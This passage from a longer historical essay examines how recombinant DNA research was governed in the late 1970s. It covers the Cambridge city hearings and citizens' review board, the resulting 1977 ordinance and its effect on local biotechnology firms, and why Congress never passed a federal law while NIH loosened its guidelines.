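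In September 1977 a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee held a hearing on how ethics should affect science policy, a question the scientists had left to others. The biologists at Asilomar had been thinking of university laboratories, so industrial safety also had to wait. The historian Robin Scheffler, quoted in OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, finds that standards for companies came later in the 1970s, first in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017) treats self-regulation as a step that, together with public discussion, can lead to proper regulation.

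Leaving a question to a later institution works only if the question is still open when the institution reaches it. The question of who would own recombinant DNA techniques was closing quickly. Science for the People reported that by 1977 General Electric already held three patents on them and Stanford's application was still pending. Anyone who wanted to keep the methods in public hands now had to take rights away from an owner. The question of whether to alter human embryos stayed open for decades because nobody could do it.

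### Who speaks for the public, and for how long

The critics' own authority can also be questioned. Jasanoff and her colleagues write that decisions about the human genome must be accountable to "humanity as a whole," but no one appointed them to speak for humanity. Like Science for the People, they can reply that they only want others to be heard, which answers most of the objection.

Part of the problem remains, because anyone who lists neglected questions is also choosing which questions count. The essay focuses on patents, inequality and corporate power, and less on people who might lose if a technology came late, such as a farmer whose crop is failing or a patient without a treatment. People in the global South also do not all want the same thing. A participant from ISAAA AfriCenter, an organization that promotes agricultural biotechnology in Africa, reported that a 2025 working group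 on relations between North and South had called for cooperation and equitable access. Such an organization does not represent Africans any more than a professor does, but it would have put different questions on the agenda.

The critics are also vague about when people have deliberated enough. The essay asks for conversations to continue "for as long as it takes to build new norms." It dismisses most existing methods of consulting the public, including citizen juries and consensus panels, as one-time exercises with narrow terms. The organizers of the 2015 summit responded to some of the essay's demands. *Governance and the Human Genome* (Finneran, 2019) notes that they invited speakers from many disciplines and countries, opened the meeting to the public and broadcast it online. Ten years later, *Introducing Perspectives from the Global Observatory for Genome Editing* (Moses, Hurlbut and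 colleagues, 2025) presented essays by engineers, theologians, activists and others. Some firmly opposed inheritable gene editing and others wanted wider access to gene editing, but they tended to agree that people need more opportunities to deliberate.

People can easily agree to more discussion when nobody has to say whether research will continue in the meantime. Letting it continue gives the scientists most of what they wanted, while halting it until the discussion ends gives the opponents most of what they wanted and a reason to prolong the discussion.

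One of the essay's examples suggests a remedy. In 2011 Germany's national Ethics Council reported on the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to forbid it, while thirteen would allow it under strict conditions. Parliament then followed the majority, requiring an ethical review of each case and the mother's informed consent. The council had considered whether to permit the practice at all, and the minority published its reasons. The members never agreed, but an elected body made the decision, and a later parliament could change it.

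## Can lay citizens judge hazardous research? Cambridge, 1976–77

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had divided the work similarly thirty-five years earlier. In 1976 its city council asked an appointed panel of residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research, whether such research would endanger public health. The council then made the decision itself. No other episode offers better evidence on whether people without special training can decide these matters, but it is a single case, and some of the participants wrote its history.

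### Harvard's planned laboratory

Mark Ptashne, a molecular biologist at Harvard, wanted to turn two rooms at the university into a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest of the four NIH containment levels. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a German study of how historians recorded the dispute, reports that NIH had provided $500,000 for it. The city required a public meeting before construction. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Harvard announced the meeting that February in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

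Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. Hubbard's husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, also objected. Worried scientists invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the plan. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) reports that the night before, she had seen *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space that escapes from a secret laboratory. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why people talked only about Cambridge. He said visitors came to Harvard from all over, so an escaped organism would concern the whole world.

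On June 8 the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran the story on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard," and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. His supporters lived mainly in industrial East Cambridge, and he suspected his father had died of a disease caught at work. He promised to keep an open mind at the hearing but announced beforehand that he opposed the project.

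### The hearings of June 23 and July 7

The first hearing began at seven in the evening and lasted until about midnight. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land," and protesters held signs reading "No Recombination without Representation." Mayor Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet," meaning their technical abbreviations, and then read a long list of questions. He asked whether everyone in the room had *E. coli* in their bodies, whether scientists ever had accidents, and whether anyone could guarantee zero risk. No one could honestly guarantee that about any laboratory. But he also reasonably asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most crowded cities.

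Ptashne said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councilor, asked what Ptashne would do if he did produce one. Ptashne replied that the risk was smaller than that of crossing the street, and Clem said that this did not answer his question. Clem was right. A low probability of an accident is a reason to allow an experiment, but a city cannot use it to predict what will happen after an accident.

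Clem admitted that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he examined how scientists had written the rules. He asked Maxine Singer, who had come to explain the guidelines NIH had released that day, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. She said the question was off topic. Clem thought it was the fundamental issue, because people with a vested interest in an activity should not be in charge of both promoting and regulating it. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT who belonged to Science for the People, compared the guidelines to safety rules for tobacco written by the tobacco industry. The comparison was unfair to the biologists, since tobacco had killed a great many people and recombinant DNA had harmed nobody, but NIH was both funding the research and regulating it.

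King also told the council that people in his laboratory poured *Salmonella*, which causes food poisoning, down the drain without killing it first. Outsiders could hardly have known this. "They may be saints over there at Harvard," he said. "In our labs, people get sick." Hubbard added that laboratory workers would carry *E. coli* out of the building on their clothes, skin and hair, whatever the air pressure inside. Both statements gave the councilors good reason to ask how scientists followed safety rules in practice, though neither showed that recombinant bacteria were dangerous.

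The evening meeting had obvious faults as a way of finding facts. The chairman had already announced his opinion, and Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Saundra Graham, another councilor, asked why anyone had handed a scientific dispute to politicians "known to make crazy decisions."

Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA experiments in the city for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment in his department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. Paul Berg and James Watson both wrote to the mayor. At the second hearing, on July 7, the council voted five to four to ask for a three-month "good faith" moratorium instead and to set up a review board.

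Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People reported at the time that it covered only experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. The group is more likely to be right, because it wanted a wider ban and complained that experiments requiring less containment were continuing.

The council later extended the moratorium by three months. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30. The moratorium delayed the scientists little, because MIT's P3 laboratories were not ready until late December and Harvard did not expect to finish its own until June, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. Science for the People had wanted scientists to wait until there was a way to consult the public, and in Cambridge that wait lasted about seven months.

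### Whom the city manager chose

James Sullivan, the city manager, picked the review board and explained his choices to the council in a letter dated August 6 (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists, but he rejected that too, since the scientists were the ones who disagreed and it would be "extremely difficult" to find any who knew the subject and had no fixed opinion about it. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. So he approached Cambridge residents from different occupations and neighborhoods.

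Accounts of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (CERB) give it seven, eight or nine members. Sullivan appointed nine. The first chairman, Francis Comunale, was the city's health commissioner, to whom the panel would report, and he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. This left eight voting members, four women and four men:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who took over as chairman
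- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councilor who had chaired a committee on health and hospitals
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- John Brusch, a physician certified in infectious diseases
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
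- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy

The panel knew more about the subject than the word "lay" suggests. It included an infectious disease specialist and a public health nurse, though nobody who worked with recombinant DNA.

Sullivan asked the members whether research at the P3 level "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City." They were to review the NIH guidelines, containment methods, ways of checking that scientists obeyed the rules, and plans for accidents such as a fire. They could hire consultants, ask for the universities' laboratory plans and take questions from residents. Sullivan did not ask them whether the research was worth doing or who would profit from it.

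### A hundred hours

The panel met about twice a week for more than four months, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had spent one morning on the rules. The panel heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The panel members questioned both sides and helped list the points still unsettled. Phillip Sharp, a biologist at MIT, invited them to the university and explained what its researchers planned to do. One member later compared the final stage to a trial in which the jurors reach agreement by wearing one another out.

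Meanwhile, the universities campaigned for public support. Scientists spoke on the radio and in a church, and gave council representatives tours of their laboratories. On a Saturday in July, ten professors and graduate students ran a booth in Kendall Square supporting the research, near a rival booth opposing it, and about 200 people visited the booths, as The Harvard Crimson's *The Curious Idle Cluster by Booths* reported. The opponents had fewer resources and sometimes weakened their own case. One residents' committee wrote to a newspaper that a nuclear accident would at least kill people quickly, whereas death from DNA experiments might be "lingering and painful."

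According to Scheffler, the panel wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. It cannot have applied this standard literally. In comments printed by Science for the People in 1977, Krimsky wrote that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogies, deductions from evolutionary theory and extravagant extrapolation from a few data. Yet the panel unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead. It seems to have concluded that the remaining risk was small enough for the city to accept if laboratories took more precautions than NIH required.

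### What Cambridge added to the NIH guidelines

The panel completed its report in December 1976, and the council received it in January. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) enacted most of the panel's recommendations on February 7. It made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city and added its own requirements.

| Subject | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
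|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Scientists with money from NIH or a few other federal agencies | Everyone using recombinant DNA in the city, including companies |
| Who oversees the work | A committee at the scientist's own institution | The same committee, with technicians and a city-approved outsider on it, and a city biohazards committee that reviews all proposals |
| Work in P3 laboratories | EK1 or EK2 bacteria, depending on the experiment | Always EK2 bacteria or safer |
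| Highest level allowed | P4 | P3 with EK2 |
| Daily safety | The responsibility of the scientist in charge | Also a written manual for the city to review, and compulsory training for all laboratory staff |
| Enforcement | Possible loss of funds | Visits by the city committee, fines of $200 a day, and possible closure |
| Relaxing the rules | Decided by NIH | City committee must also approve any experiment that NIH moves to a lower level |

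Laboratories also had to check that their bacterial strains were pure and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics. They had to try, as far as the technology allowed, to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and they had to report any unusual illness among workers to the health commissioner. The panel also wanted a national register of people who did this research, to help detect diseases that took years to appear. These proposals included the kind of health surveillance that Krimsky later criticized Asilomar for omitting.

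The rule requiring weakened EK2 bacteria in every P3 laboratory best shows the panel's reasoning. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, thought the combination would be safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes explained that some P4 experiments might later move down to P3, where the weakened bacteria would be an extra protection "at not much trouble to the researcher." Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually*, a report in the Harvard student newspaper, that the idea came from a University of Michigan study. The panel members thus used an existing expert proposal to guard against a risk they had considered, that the federal rules would loosen, and NIH began to relax those rules within two years.

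The restrictions did affect some scientists. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city was forbidding experiments that were "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Baltimore worked on animal viruses, and NIH had put much of that research above the level that Cambridge allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or leave town until their own laboratory was ready. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, acknowledged that the scientists felt handicapped but was unsympathetic. He thought the lack of a safe enough organism for an experiment was a reason to create one.

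On the night of the vote, Vellucci tried one last time to ban the research. When that failed, he joined the other eight councilors in passing the ordinance, but filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed it. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes Ackermann's reason for not supporting a ban. If scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont," a neighboring town.

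### Did the panel judge the experts or ratify them?

Krimsky thought the panel had shown that citizens could understand a complicated technical debate and reach a sensible decision. In his 1982 history, *Genetic Alchemy*, which Leber quotes, he wrote that the most significant thing about Cambridge was "the other way" it had found of making such decisions. Reviewers of the book accused him of bias because he had sat on the panel. But people who had not sat on it also admired the panel's work. Wald, who opposed the research, praised its "sober judgement," and Meselson was impressed despite his reservation about the bacteria.

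Rae Goodell, a communication scholar who helped collect interviews about the controversy at MIT, was more skeptical. In a 1979 article, also quoted by Leber, she called the Cambridge experiment "a relatively familiar beast." The city had used citizens' committees before, and this one had less technical knowledge than the others. She also thought the council had less influence than the newspapers suggested. Harvard had nearly finished approving its laboratory when the hearings began, and scientists repeated in City Hall what they had been saying on campus. The universities' publicity campaign was also much better organized than the opposition.

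Goodell's first point helps anyone who wants to copy Cambridge, because a familiar procedure is easier to repeat than a new one. Her point about expertise is fair on gene splicing but overlooks what Brusch and Hughes knew about disease. She is most convincing on the imbalance between the two sides. The critics had no institution behind them, and some biologists kept quiet because they feared their colleagues would call them cranks. King, who did speak out, remembers colleagues walking past him for years without a greeting.

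But the panel added rules that the experts disliked, which it would have had no reason to do if it were merely ratifying their views. It refused to accept that voluntary guidelines were enough, and it applied the rules to companies too. Baltimore's letter to his provost also suggests that the city had not ratified his views.

It is harder to say whether the panel judged well. Allowing the research turned out to be right, but the NIH scientists had reached the same conclusion, and a panel that believed whatever Harvard told it would have too. The additional precautions probably prevented little harm. The panel's reasoning is better evidence, especially its attention to missing data, workers' health and future changes in the rules. But some of that reasoning may have come from one person, Krimsky. Leber describes him as a philosopher of science and an expert on science policy, and his complaint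 about arguments from analogy is what one would expect from someone with that training.

The panel's success also depended on disagreement among scientists. Juries can decide technical cases because each side has a lawyer looking for weaknesses in the other side's evidence. In Cambridge, Hubbard, King and Wald looked for weaknesses in the case for the research, and technicians described what happened in laboratories after the professors went home. If the eight residents had heard only from Ptashne and Singer, they would have found it much harder to know what to ask. When nearly all the experts on a technology work for its developers, a citizens' panel may never hear the other side.

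Scheffler explains the panel's competence differently, arguing that the hearings had a lasting effect because they turned recombinant DNA from a national research policy issue into a city health issue. Residents could not calculate how often a plasmid would pass between bacteria, but they knew about sewers, crowded streets and factory work. The city also already had legal powers over threats to health. The council and the panel did best when they asked who would inspect a laboratory and whom a sick worker should tell.

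### Whether a hand-picked panel was legitimate

Sullivan chose the unelected panel by calling people he thought suitable, and a different city manager might have chosen friends of the universities. Science for the People, which admired the result, warned that other cities could not count on such a selection. Scheffler describes Krimsky, a panel member, as aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan may have appointed a sympathizer of one side while trying to avoid partisans.

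These faults are less serious because the panel only advised the council, which was free to ignore it. The councilors discussed seventeen amendments to the ordinance, rejected three and voted in public, and residents who disliked the outcome could vote them out. This gave the council a much better claim to input legitimacy than the biologists had at Asilomar. The panel may also have helped the councilors agree. They had split five to four in July, but all nine voted for the ordinance in February. Fifty years later, Clem told GBH News that appointing a committee had taken the issue away from Vellucci and other councilors who were playing to the crowd.

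The narrowness of the panel's question is a harder problem. Sullivan confined the panel to health and safety, much as the organizers had confined the debate at Asilomar. The members wrote that the controversy raised "profound philosophical issues" outside their instructions, including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, and called for a wider public discussion. They also wrote that scientists could not use the value of knowledge to justify a public risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks."

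Cambridge had some excuse for asking a narrow question, because it could close a laboratory that threatened its residents' health but had no power over patents or over what NIH chose to fund. The debate was also wider than the one at Asilomar in an important way. The council voted on whether to allow the research at all, and the people who wanted a ban made their case before they lost. The panel went beyond Sullivan's question about P3 laboratories, and the new rules applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city.

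Branton's remark about escaped organisms points to a limit on what any city can decide. An escape would also have endangered people in Boston and Somerville, who could not vote in Cambridge. The council could accept that risk for Cambridge residents, but only a larger government could accept it for everyone else. A strict rule in one city may even increase the risk to neighboring cities if the work moves there.

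### Did the ordinance bring the biotechnology industry?

Cambridge now has one of the densest concentrations of biotechnology companies in the world, and 130 of them hold permits for biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Many people credit the ordinance. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that strict rules unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and "anchored" the industry. The historian John Durant subtitled his 2010 chapter on the hearings "How community outreach catalyzed the life sciences at MIT." Sharp, who co-founded Biogen, told GBH News that settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty." Clem, who became a major developer of laboratory buildings, agrees.

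Sharp and Clem were there, but they are explaining their own success half a century later. Scheffler has better evidence, from Biogen's own papers. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one investor warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit the company's work, but its scientific advisers wanted a laboratory near MIT or Harvard. An executive reported that he had found no suitable site in Somerville and that officials in another nearby city were uneasy. He preferred Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought," while the surrounding towns were still uncertain.

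But the ordinance was not in force at the time. A 1978 city law had accidentally repealed it, and nobody noticed until Biogen asked about the rules. McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that Vellucci suspected someone connected with the universities had tampered with the ordinance. The biohazards committee had also lost so many members that it could not have enforced anything. So the text of the 1977 law cannot have been what reassured Biogen. The company was probably counting on the city having already debated the research and on its officials being familiar with the subject.

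The council restored the ordinance and called the panel back to study manufacturing. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but fought a proposal to require a new permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci against, to pass a revised ordinance that required an annual inspection instead.

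Another company's search for a site comes close to a natural experiment. The Genetics Institute, which Ptashne had helped found, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the city would not grant a permit. The company then opened a laboratory in Boston, which also had no rules. Hundreds of residents came to hearings, and the city wrote an ordinance much like Cambridge's. In 1982 the company decided to move to Cambridge, partly because its Boston building had no room for manufacturing. For this company, a town without rules was riskier than one with strict rules, because it could not predict what the residents would demand.

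The comparison suggests that the rules, and the argument that produced them, probably helped Cambridge attract companies that might otherwise have settled a few miles away. There is much less reason to think they brought the industry to the Boston area, since the companies came mainly for MIT and Harvard. In California, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation elsewhere, and the industry flourished there too. The 1977 ordinance also drove some research away at first. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

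As companies began to build expensive laboratories, the rules became more useful to them. Banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had the city's approval. By the 1990s the state's biotechnology trade association was encouraging other towns to adopt similar ordinances, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules. An industry that supports regulation may want to protect itself from local opposition as much as to protect residents. But the rules required inspections and gave residents an official to complain to.

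The city's interests changed as well. Factories had been closing for years, and a 1980 state law limited taxes on homes, so Cambridge needed business taxes. When Sullivan reconvened the panel that year, he said its purpose was not to obstruct companies. He had kept scientists off the first panel partly because they had a stake in the research, and now the city had a stake in it too. In 1982, before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive, "I'm going to roast you," but added that he wanted the company in Cambridge.

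In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president had to answer pointed questions from city officials and ended up taking water samples from the sewers near the laboratory. When Biogen opened its pilot factory the following year, Vellucci came to the ceremony and joked that the firm's treasurer was already on the way to the city offices with the taxes.

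## Why Congress did not replace self-regulation, 1976–1982

Cambridge could inspect a company like Biogen and fine it, but in most of the United States nobody could make a private company follow the NIH guidelines. In early 1977 there was, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1977), a near consensus that some form of federal legislation would eventually control the research. Congress never passed a law, and in 1982 biologists were still working under rules that NIH issued and enforced. Their system had outlasted a serious attempt to replace it, so the episode is a good test of whether restraint chosen by a small group can last once politicians take an interest.

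### The companies nobody could regulate

On June 2, 1976, three weeks before NIH issued the guidelines, Donald Fredrickson met about thirty industry representatives. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress, reports that they hesitated to commit their companies to the guidelines, mainly because they worried about trade secrets. After NIH issued the guidelines, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford, pointing out that the risk was not limited to federally funded research.

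That October the government set up a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, to find out whether existing laws could cover everyone doing recombinant DNA research. In March 1977 the committee reported that they could not and recommended a new law. The nearest substitute was section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the government control communicable diseases. But nobody had evidence connecting recombinant DNA with human disease, which a court might have asked for.

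Maxine Singer wanted a law too. In a talk that month, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed with its hearings, she said there was an urgent need to extend the guidelines "in an enforceable manner" to research done without federal funds. She added that NIH was the wrong agency to do this because it was a principal sponsor of the research. David Clem had made much the same point to her in Cambridge nine months earlier.

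### Kennedy's bill and Rogers's bill

Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977. Johnson describes proposals that ranged from licenses for laboratories to a complete halt until someone had assessed the risks. The two bills in the table got furthest. Fields's August 1977 news report, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, and Reason's magazine article, *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, describe the Senate bill. Zimmerman, a member of the House subcommittee's staff, describes the House bill in a memo, *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

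| | Kennedy's Senate bill, 1977 | House bill by Paul Rogers and Harley Staggers, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be in charge | A new commission of eleven members, six of them not biologists | The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included NIH |
| What laboratories would need | A federal license | Compliance with the NIH containment rules |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000 a day for each violation, and loss of the license | A $5,000 fine, a court order, or loss of the department's grants |
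| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

Kennedy's bill was the greater threat to self-regulation. The Senate committee argued in its report that the department should not regulate research when its own National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for so much of it. Biologists would have been a minority on the commission, although the other six members could have been physicians or physicists. According to NIH, an early draft was based on government ownership of recombinant DNA inventions, but Kennedy's later versions left out patents, one of the questions that the biologists had kept off the agenda at Asilomar.

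The House bill would have attached legal penalties to the biologists' own containment rules for two years while a commission studied the long-term uses of the technology. Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed."

### Scientists turn against the Senate bill

Many biologists had started 1977 in favor of a federal law because it might protect them from local ones. Time described their fear that local governments would impose a "hodgepodge of crippling restrictions." Johnson reports that several states and local governments did adopt their own rules, and opponents of the research also asked courts to forbid it. But Ann Arbor, Michigan, discussed local rules and passed none, while the University of Michigan's regents endorsed the NIH guidelines.

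Kennedy's bill alarmed the scientists more than the towns did. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist who had just finished a term as president of the American Society for Microbiology, brought together what he called "an amazing coalition" of more than two dozen scientific groups. They agreed that a law should put the department in charge but give much of the authority to local safety committees with substantial representation from researchers.

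Halvorson complained that the Senate bill would "delegate too much authority to lay people" on those committees. But Fields reports that the bill reserved only a third of the seats for nonbiologists from outside the institution, who could still be scientists. The coalition found the bill then before the House mostly acceptable. The coalition would have accepted a law that enforced the biologists' own rules, as long as it left control roughly where it was.

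Harvard's researchers believed that, because of the Cambridge moratorium, a California laboratory had beaten them to a discovery in the spring of 1977. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 report in the student newspaper, describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Harvard wanted federal rules to override local ones, and it withdrew its support from Rogers's first bill when an amendment weakened the override.

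Staggers, the committee chairman, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Congress had turned to one of the institutions it meant to regulate, much as NIH had turned to the biologists. Staff members said the lobbyist's draft contained procedural errors, and Rogers wrote another that restored the override.

The lobbyists also had new evidence. Roy Curtiss, who had argued in 1974 for tighter restrictions than the moratorium letter proposed, wrote to Fredrickson that, based on his own experiments, the usual K-12 bacteria and vectors posed no danger to people. In June 1977 infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the alleged hazards were unsubstantiated. Another report suggested that simple and complex organisms exchange genes in nature. Scientists circulated these findings widely, sometimes before publication.

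This evidence was better than the assurances of 1975. Curtiss had reversed his earlier public position, and the Falmouth experts had the kind of experience that Ephraim Anderson had found missing at Asilomar. However, NIH had chosen those experts, and their judgment that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic did not settle the risk from other organisms biologists might use.

### Deadlock over local rules

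The Senate committee approved Kennedy's bill in July 1977, but in October the majority leader, Robert Byrd, had it moved to a part of the calendar for business the Senate had set aside. The House bill cleared its committees the following spring, but neither bill came to a floor vote.

Zimmerman thought safety had little to do with the bills' failure, because everyone in Congress who worked on them accepted the NIH standards. In Zimmerman's account, members overloaded the bills with amendments about administrative details, and many of the scientists who objected did not understand administrative law. Zimmerman had worked on the legislation and may have been too ready to blame its critics. Still, the two main bills shared the same safety rules and differed over who would administer them.

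The hardest dispute was over local rules. Kennedy wanted cities to be free to set stricter standards, while Harvard would not accept a law without a strong override of local rules. Chira quotes a White House official who thought Cambridge had "worked out a liveable compromise" and did not want to undo it. The success of the Cambridge ordinance made a national law harder to pass, because its admirers wanted to protect it and the universities wanted Congress to override such rules.

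By the spring of 1978 Kennedy was losing interest in his bill. On June 1, he, Javits and four other senators wrote to Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, acknowledging that a law would probably not pass. They asked him to use his existing powers to fix the problems.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the loss of momentum: the new findings, the lobbying, and a wider role for the RAC, NIH's advisory committee. The RAC's role had changed little before 1978, when only two of its members were nonscientists. The new findings probably mattered most, because they made it safe for Congress to do nothing. Legislators who believed that an epidemic was likely would have found it much harder to let a disagreement about city ordinances stop them from passing a law. The lobbying then helped keep them from agreeing before the fear wore off.

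### Califano opens the committee

Califano was more willing than NIH to involve outsiders. In June 1978 he kept the power to appoint the RAC's members, which earlier secretaries had left to the NIH director. In September his department held a public hearing, where unions and public interest groups spoke as well as scientists and companies. More than 170 people and organizations sent letters.

The revised guidelines of December 22, 1978, reflected some of what they said. At least a fifth of the members of each local safety committee now had to come from outside the institution, and the public could see most of the committee's records. NIH had to publish any proposed change to the rules at least thirty days before the RAC discussed it in open session. A week later Califano's department added fourteen members to the RAC, six of them nonbiologists. By September 1980 the RAC had nine specialists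 in molecular biology and related fields, seven other scientists, and eight members from law, public policy, the environment and health.

A committee with a wider range of expertise could catch hazards that a narrower one missed. One applicant wanted to use DNA from a species that makes a powerful nerve poison but did not mention the poison. A RAC member who knew the species pointed it out, and the committee rejected the application. The case is little evidence for the value of public members, however. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the committee still dealt mostly with technical matters. In June 1982 the RAC considered adding a ban on biological weapons to the guidelines, but decided that the 1972 treaty already covered them.

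The reform did not make the rules binding on privately funded research, the gap that had prompted the campaign for a law. Califano asked the Food and Drug Administration to require drug companies to comply, but several commenters questioned whether the agency had the legal authority. In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstaining, to support compulsory rules for everyone. Califano went ahead with a voluntary program instead.

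Companies then began sending the RAC their plans for large-scale production, although the committee had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. It could not punish a company that broke the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the RAC was giving its approval without any authority.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had broken the rules. It also gave two reasons why they might obey without a law. A court would probably use the guidelines to judge whether a company had been careless, and a scandal could revive the bills in Congress. The threat of legislation might not influence companies that entered the field after it had stopped looking likely.

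### Did evidence or politics loosen the rules?

The loosening should have followed the collapse of the bills if self-protection explains it, or the evidence if good faith does. The table compares the main dates.

| Date | In Congress | Evidence and expert opinion | The NIH rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 1977 | Senate committee works on Kennedy's bill and approves it | Falmouth experts find the hazards unsubstantiated | RAC meets twice to revise the guidelines |
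| September–October 1977 | Senate sets Kennedy's bill aside | | NIH publishes a looser draft |
| January–April 1978 | House committees approve their bill | Virologists at Ascot, in England, recommend lower containment for most viruses | |
| June 1978 | Six senators concede that a law is unlikely | | |
| December 1978 | | | NIH lowers containment for most experiments |
| April 1979 | | NIH publishes a plan for a program to assess the risks | |
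| January–February 1980 | Senator Adlai Stevenson introduces a bill to make companies report their work; nothing happens | EMBO's committee receives the results of its mouse-virus test | NIH relaxes the rules for many K-12 experiments |
| July 1981 | | | NIH exempts K-12 research |

The simplest version of the self-protection theory does not fit these dates. The RAC started revising the rules while Kennedy's bill was moving forward, and NIH published the looser draft a month before the Senate set the bill aside. A committee trying to look strict to Congress would have waited. The changes took effect only in December 1978, six months after the senators gave up, but Califano's extra hearing and comment period explain at least part of that delay.

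Some critics, including Pamela Lippe, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, accused NIH of the opposite maneuver, wanting to soften the standards before a law came into force. Bernard Talbot, an NIH spokesman, replied that the proposals were a year old and predated the legislation. They did predate the 1978 House bill, but the Senate had already held a hearing on Kennedy's bill in April 1977, a month before the RAC met to revise the rules, so the dates don't rule out Lippe's suspicion.

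NIH's relaxed rules matched the evidence well for K-12 and less well for viruses. By the time NIH relaxed the K-12 rules, experts in infectious disease had already concluded that the strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The December 1978 revision also lowered containment for most work with viruses, based largely on the argument of the virologists at Ascot that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, which laboratories already did. EMBO's test later supported them, but its results reached EMBO's committee more than a year after the rules had changed. NIH's plan for a risk assessment program was also several months late.

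Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who had spoken at the Cambridge hearing, said that NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever." He overstated his case, because Cassata and de Chadarevian report that two of the Ascot workshop's organizers were running risk experiments at an NIH institute. He could more fairly have complained that NIH acted on the experts' judgment before it had many of the measurements.

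Foreign competition probably influenced that judgment. Two European groups gained about a year's head start in copying the DNA of the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited this work.

On balance, the order of events suggests that the rules were loosened mainly because expert opinion changed, and that competition sped up the process. The collapse of the bills may have made the new rules easier to adopt, but it cannot explain why the RAC began drafting them.

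In November 1980 NIH stopped registering and reviewing about 97 percent of permitted experiments, leaving them to the local committees. Evidence that an experiment is safe is a good reason to relax its containment, but a weaker reason for NIH to stop checking whether laboratories follow the remaining rules, especially since it already knew of three violations.

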